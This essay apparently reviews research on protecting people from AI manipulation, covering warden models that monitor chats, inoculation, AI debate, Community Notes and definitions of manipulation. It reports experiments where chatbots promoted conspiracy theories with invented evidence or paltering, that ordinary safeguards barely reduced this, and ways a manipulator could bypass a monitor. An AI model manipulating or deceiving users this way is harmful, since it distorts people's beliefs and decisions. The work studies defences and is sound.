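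Tarsney considers several ways to provide defensive systems. Regulators could run them and require the systems' notes on all AI-generated content, AI companies could agree to use systems from reputable organisations, or non-profits could offer them as browser plugins. He would accept the compulsory version only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral. Collecting the training feedback from a random sample of the population could support this neutrality, but the sample could still share a prejudice, which the system might learn.

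Outside auditors could test a warden for bias by giving it pairs of conversations that differ in only one respect, such as which bank sells the fund or which party a speaker supports. If it warned people about one version more often, the auditors would know that something was wrong. Using wardens from competing providers would also make it harder for any one of them to mislead Ruth unnoticed.

Ruth's privacy is easier to protect if the warden runs on her own computer. The model in AI Watchdog was too large for most people's machines, so the researchers ran it on a server. But in the simulations, two wardens best balanced catching adversaries with leaving honest assistants alone, and one of them was Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop. If it worked as well with real people, Ruth wouldn't have to send her conversations to another company.

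### Judgement or deference?

Even an honest and accurate warden might lead Ruth to stop thinking for herself. The warnings in AI Watchdog changed what people chose without making them any better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted examples. People who saw the dismissible warnings flagged no more of them than people who had no help, within the margin of error. The researchers hypothesise that the warnings worked by prompting a quick reaction rather than careful thought. If so, a mistaken warning might change people's choices just as much.

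But without a warden, Ruth might rely on the broker's adviser rather than her own judgement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single conversation. Someone who knows little about investing has to trust somebody, and a warden with no fee at stake is a better choice than the broker's adviser. The warden can also explain its reasons, and Ruth is free to ignore it.

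Researchers could test whether people use that freedom. They could include a few deliberately mistaken warnings and count how many participants gave up a good choice despite seeing the evidence for it. After several weeks, they could take the warden away and have both its former users and people who had never had one talk to a new manipulative chatbot. If the former users resisted better, they would have learned something from the notes. If they did worse, they would have come to depend on the warden, and a manipulator could get round it by reaching them where the warden couldn't monitor the conversation, such as on the phone.

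## Can training, counter-argument or shared tools undo manipulation?

Ruth can't have a warden on every phone call, but she always has her own judgement. Training could improve it beforehand, someone arguing the other side could correct it afterwards, and shared tools could let her use other people's checking. Counter-argument has the strongest experimental support, but the AI systems that can talk people out of false beliefs are about as good at talking people into them.

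### Practising on weakened tricks

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. People receive a warning that someone may try to manipulate them, a weak version of the attempt, and a rebuttal. The warning makes them alert, and the rebuttal gives them a counter-argument to use. Ruth might read a made-up message claiming that a fund closes to new customers at midnight, and an explanation of how false deadlines stop people from comparing prices. If a real adviser later invented a deadline, she would have seen the trick before.

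Nobody can predict every false claim, so recent versions of inoculation mostly teach people to recognize the techniques used to mislead them. In the online game Bad News, players practice these techniques by posing as producers of misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything.

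The improvement can be small outside the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2022, viewers shown inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements became about 5 percentage points better at identifying a manipulative technique. The effects also fade. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that written and video inoculation could work for about a month, that the effects of games wore off sooner, and that reminders slowed the decline. More intensive teaching isn't necessarily better. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites an hour-long, in-person course in India that didn't measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

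Recognising manipulation is also a different skill from judging whether a claim is true. In five studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but improved their ability to tell true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

### Does training work against a chatbot?

Almost all of this research used posts, headlines and videos rather than conversations. The AI Watchdog experiment is an exception, because its participants talked with a chatbot. Two groups learned about manipulative patterns beforehand, and others received warnings during their chats. Neither of the two groups taught beforehand followed significantly fewer of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions than people who had no help. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it gives us no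 reason to expect a large one.

A short warning did better in a much larger study. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident while making mistakes, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, and didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

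This warning is only half of McGuire's method, since it gives people no weakened example to practise on. It fits the earlier finding that telling people what a chatbot is for protects them better than telling them it is an AI system. The reduction was only 1.8 points out of 100 in one experiment and 3.2 in the other, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. We also don't know whether such a warning makes people more discerning or, like the warden, puts some of them off good advice too.

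People might instead learn from experience which advisers to trust, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this depends on feedback. Their participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time. Ruth might have to wait 20 years for such feedback on her adviser.

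A training course could provide the missing feedback by letting people practise on a manipulative chatbot and then showing them what it had done. To test the course, researchers would need to wait a month, then have the trainees talk to a new manipulative chatbot and an honest one. The honest chatbot is needed to check whether trainees had only learned to reject everything.

### What BRIES tested

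AI systems could also produce a steady supply of practice material. Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense*, describe BRIES, short for Building Resilient Information Ecosystems, a design with four parts:

- The Twister writes manipulative versions of a text.
- The Detector identifies the techniques in it.
- The Defender rewrites the text to resist manipulation.
- The Assessor estimates what the rewriting achieved.

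No people took part in the experiments. The researchers left out the Twister and used an existing collection of synthetic texts. The Detector looked for 23 techniques, and its success varied with the language model running it. Appeals to authority and fear were fairly easy to detect. Red herrings, which draw attention away from the point, as when a broker keeps changing the subject from fees, were among the hardest. Several models often scored below 0.20 on them, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

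BRIES also uses "inoculation" in an unusual sense. The Defender was instructed to correct the fallacies in a text while keeping all its information, so readers would get a cleaned-up text instead of practice at resisting a bad one. The Assessor then used software to score properties such as sadness, moral language and how detectable the manipulation was. These scores can't show whether reading the corrected texts makes anyone harder to manipulate.

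### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Counter-argument can help people who haven't prepared. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the study of 19 models, by contrast, political persuasion lost more than half its effect within a month.

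*Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to that study, tested what made the conversations work. The effect shrank sharply only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counter-argument. An AI that provided relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone still reduced belief by 11.6 points out of 100. Shorter replies, with about half as many words and a third fewer claims, worked about as well as longer ones. So a good rebuttal may not need the large number of claims that helped AI systems beat expert debaters.

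The researchers told one group that the AI would try to persuade them, and the warning didn't clearly make it less persuasive. But the margin of error includes a loss of about 6 points, which would be more than half of the usual effect, so the experiment can't settle whether warnings weaken dishonest arguments but not honest ones.

### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories. They recruited 3,996 Americans across four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and was randomly assigned an AI that argued for or against it. The AI was allowed to invent evidence, except where noted in the table. Automated fact-checking then rated its claims.

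| AI system | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary safeguards | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
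| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. It promoted the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 was the only model that usually argued against the theory it had been told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

Participants didn't seem to notice that they were being misled. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the AI that debunked them, and its arguments as stronger. Trust in AI also rose more among participants who talked to the AI that promoted conspiracies.

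Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the debunking roughly as effective. In some conversations the AI began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An AI can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out its innocent explanation, just as Ruth's adviser can quote a fund's excellent returns and leave out its fee. A developer can give its model this instruction to use only accurate arguments, but a manipulator who runs his own model can remove it.

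### Can a correction undo the damage?

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a conspiracy-promoting AI then had a corrective conversation with another AI. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the conspiracy by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. It also more than reversed the effect of GPT-4o with ordinary safeguards.

This is encouraging, but the correction had several advantages that Ruth might not have. It came immediately, before the new belief could influence any decisions. Participants first read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. The correcting AI had the whole earlier conversation and even the manipulator's instructions, so it could target its rebuttal. The researchers also didn't measure whether the correction lasted.

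Ruth could recreate part of this by saving her adviser's messages and asking another chatbot to challenge them before she invests. A bank could ask her to do so during a cooling-off period. Neither would help much if she had already transferred the money to a fraudster.

### Hearing both sides at once

Ruth could also hear the opposing case before she makes up her mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

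Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known developments in science and technology as subject matter in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken view of the general topic.

| Study | Accuracy with two opposed AIs | Accuracy with one AI adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
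| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Accuracy rose in both studies, so the truth had some advantage when people could compare the two sides' arguments. But when a single adviser argued for a false answer to people who had begun with the true one, only 49% of them kept the true answer.

An opponent is especially useful against paltering. A fact-checker who examines each of the broker's sentences may find nothing false, but an AI arguing for another fund has a reason to mention the fee the broker left out. Even so, people were still wrong about 30% of the time in one study and 42% in the other. Both studies also used equally capable debaters, and Ruth's broker may have a more persuasive AI than she does.

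Truth seems to have much less of an advantage when people hear only one side. In the conspiracy experiments, promoting and debunking a theory did not differ consistently in average effect, although debunking more often produced very large changes. Among participants who talked to the unsafeguarded model, 16% moved at least 40 points when it debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Jones and colleagues found that persuaders did better arguing for true answers than false ones only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

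In the last of the conspiracy experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after their conversations. Debunking lowered the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while promoting the theory had much less effect on sharing. People may be more cautious about a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake, which would slow the spread of a false belief even if many people privately accepted it.

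None of these experiments shows what happens when opposed AI persuaders argue about political values, where there may be no correct answer. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear a case for a policy, a case against it, both or neither. If the people who heard both ended up with the same average view as those who heard neither, the effects would have cancelled out. That would stop the better-funded side from winning by putting out more messages, but it wouldn't show that anyone had reasoned well.

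### Notes that opponents both find helpful

Most people won't arrange a debate about every claim they meet, so it would help if they could share the work. Community Notes does this on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which ones appear, so X uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm explains each rating like this:

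rating = usual rating + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings across many notes, without data on anyone's politics, and looks for the values that best explain all the ratings. It attributes approval of a note to slant if only one camp likes it, and to helpfulness if both do. A note generally needs a helpfulness score of about 0.40 to appear.

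Suppose 80 left-leaning people, with a viewpoint of 1, and 20 right-leaning people, with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. Everyone's usual rating is 0.25, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful.

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Slant | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 95% | 25% | 81% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.45 |

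Note A would win a vote, but only Note B would appear. For Note A, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.95 on the left and 0.25 + 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.25 on the right, and both values match the ratings.

Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that posts received about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happens before the note appears. These figures measure how far posts spread, not what readers believe.

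Agreement between opponents is also an imperfect test of truth. An accurate note may never appear if one camp rejects it. One operator could use many fake accounts to pose as both camps and approve a misleading note, so the system needs a way to limit how many accounts each operator can control.

Ruth's conversation is private, so volunteers can't attach a note to it. But they could write one about the fund, and her browser or phone could show it whenever an adviser recommended that fund.

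### What exists and what is only a sketch

Extending notes to everything people read is one of several proposals for using AI to improve how a society forms its beliefs. Owain Evans and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in *Truthful AI* (2021). They proposed a standard under which AI systems must avoid negligent falsehoods, which are false statements a system could reasonably have avoided, and institutions to test whether systems met it. Such a standard wouldn't be enough by itself, because a system that palters misleads people with true statements, and every one of them could pass.

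The research organisation Forethought has since sketched five tools, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Design Sketches for Collective Epistemics*. They are meant to help create a society in which honesty is usually the best policy because other people reliably catch lies and evasions.

| Proposed tool | What it could do for Ruth | Closest thing that exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community notes for everything | Show a note about the fund's fee wherever the fund comes up | Notes on social media posts |
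| Rhetoric highlighting | Mark loaded phrases in the adviser's messages | DISARM, a prototype that got its labels from the manipulator's own plans |
| Reliability tracking | Show how often the broker's past claims were right | Scorecards that fact-checkers compile by hand for some politicians |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Show how honest the model behind the adviser is | Research tests such as the Attempt to Persuade Eval |
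| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim about the fund's returns back to the original data | Signed records showing where a file came from |

Provenance tracing is the most ambitious of these, because it would apply to ideas and statistics as well as files. According to Longterm Wiki, it would show the chain of citations, the original data, the assumptions behind them and a reliability score for each link. If ten websites praising the fund's returns had all copied one press release, Ruth would see that they shared a single source.

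Goldhaber argues in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that this kind of checking would be easier if documents carried information about where they came from and who wrote them. People could ask for more assurance when more is at stake, from someone's word up to a cryptographic guarantee. He thinks AI makes the idea more practical because these records no longer have to follow one precise format.

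Reliability scores would be easy to game if they counted every claim equally. A broker could publish 99 accurate but trivial statements and one lie about fees, and still score 99%. A useful score would give more weight to claims that affect people's decisions, but somebody would have to choose the weights. A fraudster could also escape a bad score by renaming his firm.

### Will the people who need these tools use them?

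As with wardens, the people most at risk may be the least likely to look for these tools. The conspiracy experiments didn't test this, because their participants had agreed to take part, and the 2026 experiments included only people who were unsure about their theory. A committed believer might refuse to open the chat, or close it at the first counter-argument.

There is better evidence that such people would benefit if the help reached them. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so at least some people whom an AI can easily mislead are also easy to correct. Political identity and age didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. In the COVID-19 study, sceptical participants improved in accuracy about as much as those with mainstream views after hearing both sides.

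The best answer is to design tools that people don't have to seek out. Readers on X see a note without asking, and a chatbot company could show a warning like Orchinik and Rand's before a sales conversation. This works only where a platform or company cooperates. The fraudster's website wouldn't show a warning, but the visitor's browser or phone still could.

People who do check can also protect those who don't. Suppose a broker steers 1,000 customers towards its high-fee fund, and only 20 of them look the fund up. If one of those 20 writes a note that appears by default, the other 980 may see it. The broker could respond by giving honest advice to customers who seem likely to check and steering only the rest. To catch that, customers would have to pool their conversations so that someone could compare the advice each of them received.

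## How can manipulation be told from a good argument?

A warden, a regulator and the author of a community note all have to decide whether a message is manipulative or merely persuasive. When Ruth's adviser lies about a fee, anyone who looks up the fee can tell. But people also talk to chatbots about whether to eat meat, how much they owe their parents and what a good society would look like. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, so it is hard to tell whether someone who changes their mind has been tricked or has learned something.

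### Why attack may be easier than defence

Wei Dai, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this puts defenders at a disadvantage. He imagined a world with many AI systems, some pursuing goals of their own and others serving particular owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values in his favour, even if they lost more than he gained. Dai's argument runs roughly like this:

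1. A manipulator can easily measure success, by checking whether the target has adopted the values he wanted or begun to act in ways that benefit him.
2. AI systems can learn to get better at whatever their trainers can measure.
3. Nobody has an agreed measure that separates manipulation from useful information and discussion, so it is much harder to train an AI system to defend people.
4. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but this would badly hinder their own moral development.
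5. Manipulating people's values is therefore easier than defending them.

The ban on contact would have to include other humans, because a friend might be repeating what an AI system had told her.

Dai also worried that even a well-meaning AI system, asked for help with a moral question, might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. He compared this to adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a machine-learning system fail badly, such as a photograph that image-recognition software misidentifies because a few pixels have been altered. He suspected that human values give sensible answers only in a fairly small range of situations, and that a powerful AI system could unintentionally push people outside that range.

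### How well the premises hold up

A manipulator can easily measure success when the goal is a quick result, such as a sale or a changed opinion rating, and many manipulators need only one purchase or one vote. Lasting changes in values are harder to measure. The AI's effect in the debating contest had mostly faded months later, and a rating of a policy isn't a deep value such as loyalty to one's family. Someone who wanted to change people's values permanently might have to wait months to find out whether each attempt had worked.

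There is also evidence that AI systems can learn from such measurements, though persuasion post-training has so far produced only modest gains. A large company could put far more effort into this training than researchers have, so we don't know how much larger the gains could become.

A defensive AI's success is easiest to measure when a question has a known right answer. Trainers then don't need a definition of manipulation. They can have volunteers talk to a mix of manipulative and honest chatbots, and reward the defensive AI whenever the volunteers end up with the right answer. This makes the defender's success as easy to measure as the attacker's. The experiments with wardens already scored people's decisions this way.

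This covers most of what Ruth needs, many false claims about medicine, history and who is speaking, and parts of moral disputes. Suppose a chatbot argues that a country should legalise assisted dying. A defensive AI could learn to correct false claims about whether requests rose in other countries that did so, because that is a factual question. The argument also depends on whether a patient's right to choose outweighs the risk that other patients will feel obliged to die, which is not a factual question.

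On that second question, the trainer has no set of correct answers to train against. If he rewarded the defensive AI for keeping people's views unchanged, it would learn to block good arguments along with bad ones. If he rewarded it for moving people towards his own view, he would have built another manipulator. Tarsney's proposal to reward it for bringing people closer to what they would conclude after informed reflection is more promising, but it assumes that a person would reach much the same conclusion wherever their reflection started.

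Researchers could test this assumption by giving several hundred people the same arguments about assisted dying over a few weeks, in random order, and then asking for their considered views. If the order made no difference, trainers could use those views as a target for the defensive AI. If 62% of those who began with the patient's right to choose ended up in favour, compared with 48% of those who began with the risk to other patients, the AI would be protecting whichever view its trainers' choice of order had produced.

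Even a stable answer might be wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem as one where society's values change over time and people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this assumes there are no moral truths. He pointed out that mathematicians want to believe what is true, and don't merely have preferences about how their beliefs develop. If morality is like that, everyone could reflect carefully, agree and still be mistaken.

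The warning about cutting off contact also applies mainly to morals and politics, since Ruth's moral development wouldn't suffer if she blocked every financial advertisement. Even on moral questions, she could refuse to talk to chatbots but keep talking to friends, accepting the risk that some of them were repeating a chatbot's arguments. Christiano described a much more extreme option, in which someone reflects in seclusion, at their own pace, and takes control of their resources only when they are ready. This would require an AI system that reliably looked after the person's interests in the meantime, and it wouldn't help someone who has to vote next month.

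Dai's conclusion is therefore strongest for contested values and much weaker for matters of fact. It also concerns only how hard each kind of system is to train, but a manipulator still has to find listeners.

### Can people check arguments for themselves?

One reply to Dai was that people have a safeguard that image-recognition software lacks, because they can reason explicitly and notice when a quick intuition is unreliable. This ability has served people well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved.

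Dai agreed that with enough time and friendly discussion, explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements. But he thought it was often wrong in the short run, and that perhaps only a few people were good enough at it. He saw the confusion people feel when their reasoning and intuition disagree as a useful warning. The warning fails if both are wrong in the same direction, which often happens when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or if the person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought the warning often worked against human manipulators, although cults and Nazism were among its failures, but he doubted that it would work against a more powerful AI system.

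Another reply put more trust in intuition. If someone's theory implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, their horror at the idea ought to stop them. That is a good reason to take such feelings seriously, but people have also defended injustice because of strong feelings. Many once felt disgust at interracial marriage, and those who argued against them were right.

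The experiments described earlier give some support to each side. People hardly noticed when a chatbot was making false claims, but their accuracy improved when they could question two opposed AIs. Those experiments tested factual claims, so they don't show whether people can catch a bad moral argument.

### The advantage of a simple aim

Dai described a second asymmetry, between those with simple values and those with complex and uncertain ones. Suppose a man cares only about the glory of his god. He thinks he has nothing left to learn about morals, so he can tell his AI system to block any message that might change his values. His neighbour cares about her family, strangers, animals and future generations, and isn't sure how to weigh them against each other. She wants to hear arguments that might improve her view, so she can't block every message that might change her values. An AI system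 with a single fixed goal would have the same advantage over her.

Her own AI system would also have trouble helping her. It can ask her what she values, but Dai pointed out that the question itself might influence her. "Would you want your mother to suffer?" and "Would you want your mother to feel like a burden?" could lead her to different views on assisted dying.

The man isn't fully protected. He still needs to know what is happening in the world, and a manipulator could mislead him about which actions would glorify his god without challenging that aim. Many people with strong convictions also belong to communities that argue about what those convictions require. But Dai seems right that if two people differ only in how open they are to changing their values, the more open one is easier to manipulate. This is awkward, because the same openness lets people correct their moral mistakes.

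### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on its urgency

Christiano agreed that some inputs lead people to behave badly by their own standards, and that reasoning well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he estimated that work on this problem was perhaps a tenth as valuable as work on getting AI systems to do what their users want. Dai considered the two risks comparable. He said that about 20 people were working full-time on the second problem and, as far as he knew, nobody was working on the first, so even Christiano's estimate would justify two people working on the first. Christiano was happy with roughly that ratio.

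Another respondent considered defence against manipulation less urgent because the threat seemed further away. That reason has become weaker since AI systems began to out-argue champion debaters, although nobody has shown that AI can permanently change people's deepest values.

Some respondents wanted to concentrate on preventing the contest, which might be better than winning it. For example, owners of powerful AI systems could agree not to interfere with one another's values. Dai replied that such systems might cooperate very well, or even merge, but that the terms would reflect how much power each side already had. People with complex and uncertain values would have less bargaining power if everyone knew they were easier to manipulate. An agreement between large owners also wouldn't bind a fraudster with an altered open-weight model.

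### What philosophers mean by manipulation

An agreed definition of manipulation would help even where there is no right answer, because trainers could use it to label examples. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) sorts most of them into three groups.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers almost nothing a chatbot writes, though it would cover subliminal advertising if that worked as people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum more usefully define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But this leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are familiar kinds of manipulation even though their targets usually know what is going on. Counting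 every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since it would include graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to a job interview.

Others see manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or pay too much attention to something unimportant. Iago does all of this to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account but rejects it. Supporters of the account disagree about whether the influencer must regard the belief or emotion as faulty or whether it must actually be faulty.

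A test based on the influencer's own view is hard to apply to AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that it works better for a person who uses AI to commit fraud than for an AI system that has become manipulative without anyone intending it, because people generally think AI systems lack intentions. Noggle discusses several ways round this, including saying that an algorithm manipulates people if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it.

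A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. For instance, a patient may take a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. Few philosophers think all manipulation is like this, so several define it as either trickery or pressure. That covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues that both lead people into mistakes, because trickery gives them faulty beliefs or feelings and pressure gets them to act against their better judgement.

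Shlomo Cohen doubts that any combination of these ideas will work. In a 2025 book, he argues that manipulation has no strict definition or sharp boundary. In his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether it exploits psychological weaknesses, how open it is and whether its effects are unwanted. If he is right, further research won't produce the clean test that defenders lack, though it might produce a useful scale.

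Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take a similar approach but with AI in mind. They suggest looking at four things:

- **Incentive:** whether changing people earned the system more reward in training.
- **Intent:** whether it behaves as though it were planning to influence people, rather than doing so by chance.
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way it is trying to change them.
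- **Harm:** whether people end up worse off than they would have been without it.

They don't combine these into a single definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, or may manipulate them by chance, so an incentive alone proves little. They think manipulation probably does require covertness, because someone who knows about an influence and willingly accepts it is open to persuasion in the ordinary sense.

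Tarsney counts influence as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse after informed reflection, or under "semi-ideal" conditions, regardless of how the influence works. This test doesn't depend on what an AI system intends, but applying it requires knowing what people would choose under those conditions.

### Four difficult cases

The accounts agree about most lies and threats. They come apart in less obvious cases, such as these:

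- A chatbot gives a voter called Daniel 25 true facts in favour of a new nuclear power station and none against it.
- A companion app tells a user who is going to bed that it can't bear to be alone.
- A chatbot gives a woman called Maria a sound argument that she should stop paying for her mother's expensive care and use the money to save several strangers. In a sound argument, the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. Maria finds the conclusion repugnant.
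- A chatbot that calls itself a neutral health guide truthfully corrects a man's belief that a vaccine causes infertility. The vaccine's maker secretly runs the chatbot to increase sales.

| Account | Daniel's 25 facts | The companion's plea | Maria's argument | The vaccine correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if he can't easily see that they are one-sided | No | No | Yes, if a hidden purpose is enough |
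| Trickery | Yes, if the omissions mislead him | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | No | Only about who is speaking |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Carroll and colleagues | Partly covert, harm disputed | Open, harm probably small | Open, harm disputed | Partly covert, no obvious harm |
| Choice after reflection | Depends on the missing facts | Yes, if she would rather have left | Depends on what she would conclude | No |

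Daniel's case resembles what Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion but leaves out a true fact because it might lead the other person away from that conclusion. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and avoids mentioning facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him.

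Breakey allows a persuader who is short of time to concentrate on the strongest points, but a chatbot that had room for 25 facts had room for one on the other side. But if Daniel knows that the chatbot belongs to the campaign for the power station, he can expect a one-sided case, as he would from a salesperson. The same 25 facts could therefore be manipulative on a website presented as neutral and acceptable on the campaign's own. On Tarsney's account, all that matters is whether the missing facts would have changed Daniel's choice, whichever website he was using.

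The companion's plea clearly pressures the user, but it is hard to call it hidden. Carroll and colleagues say that people who are aware of an influence and don't accept it face coercion rather than manipulation. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and the user can close the app. The plea therefore seems to fall between their categories. Whether it is trickery depends on whether the user's guilt is appropriate, which in turn depends on whether the companion can suffer. Most people would say that it can't, but a detector would need some view on this before it could apply the trickery account.

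By most accounts, Maria's chatbot isn't manipulating her, but only because we have stipulated that its argument is sound, which Maria can't know. If she is certain that abandoning her mother would be wrong, she can reasonably infer that one of the premises is false, even if she can't find it. People who agree with her may call the argument a trick, and people who accept its conclusion will call it honest. Harm doesn't settle whether the chatbot is manipulating her, because her mother loses and the strangers gain, and the argument is about how to weigh that loss against that gain.

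The version of the trickery account that relies on the influencer's own view would, oddly, count a sound argument as manipulation if the chatbot's operator believed it was bad when he used it on Maria. The opposite error is more worrying, because a detector that flagged arguments as manipulative because people found them repugnant would have warned slaveholders about arguments against slavery.

The accounts disagree most about the vaccine case. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that deception and a lack of transparency always bypass people's rational decision-making, and Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. Both groups would object to the chatbot even though everything it says about the vaccine is true. Tarsney's account gives no reason to object if the man makes the choice he would have made with full information.

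Breakey's "sunlight test" helps to separate the two concerns. A method of persuasion passes if it would still work when the other person understood and consented to it. If the man would accept the evidence after learning who was paying for the chatbot, the secrecy made little difference to his belief. If he wouldn't, disclosure would leave him with a false belief.

Disclosure is still worth insisting on, because the man can't know whether the company would have corrected him if the truth had been bad for sales. The same chatbot might have kept quiet about a real side effect of the vaccine. A rule that judged only whether each message was true would miss this problem, which lies in how the company chooses what to tell him.

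### What a detector would have to observe

Each account also calls for different evidence, and much of it isn't in the conversation:

| Account | What the detector needs to know | Where it could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence | What the person has noticed, and what the system is trying to do | The person's own answers, the system's instructions |
| Trickery | Which facts are missing, and whether an emotion suits the situation | Outside sources, knowledge of the person's life |
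| Pressure | What the system makes people feel or lose if they refuse | Mostly the conversation |
| Incentive and intent | What training rewarded, and whether the system adapts to keep its influence | Training records, repeated tests |
| Harm, or choice after reflection | What the person would otherwise have believed or chosen | Comparison groups with no chatbot, or with more information and time |

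A warden that sees only the chat can therefore detect pressure more easily than other kinds of manipulation. Detecting most of the other kinds requires outside sources, or access to the AI system or the person it is talking to.

An auditor could look for an incentive by tracing how Ruth's adviser earned its reward in training. If its messages changed customers' opinions of a fund, those opinions led to purchases, and the purchases earned reward, the adviser had an incentive to change opinions. The auditor could look for intent by playing a customer who stops responding to flattery. If the adviser switched to fear, and then to false deadlines when fear failed, that would suggest it was following a plan.

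Covertness is hard to measure even when everyone cooperates. Carroll and colleagues note that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and somebody has to choose that alternative. Daniel's views might have developed one way if he had read nothing and another way if he had used a rival's chatbot, and neither outcome is obviously the natural one to compare against.

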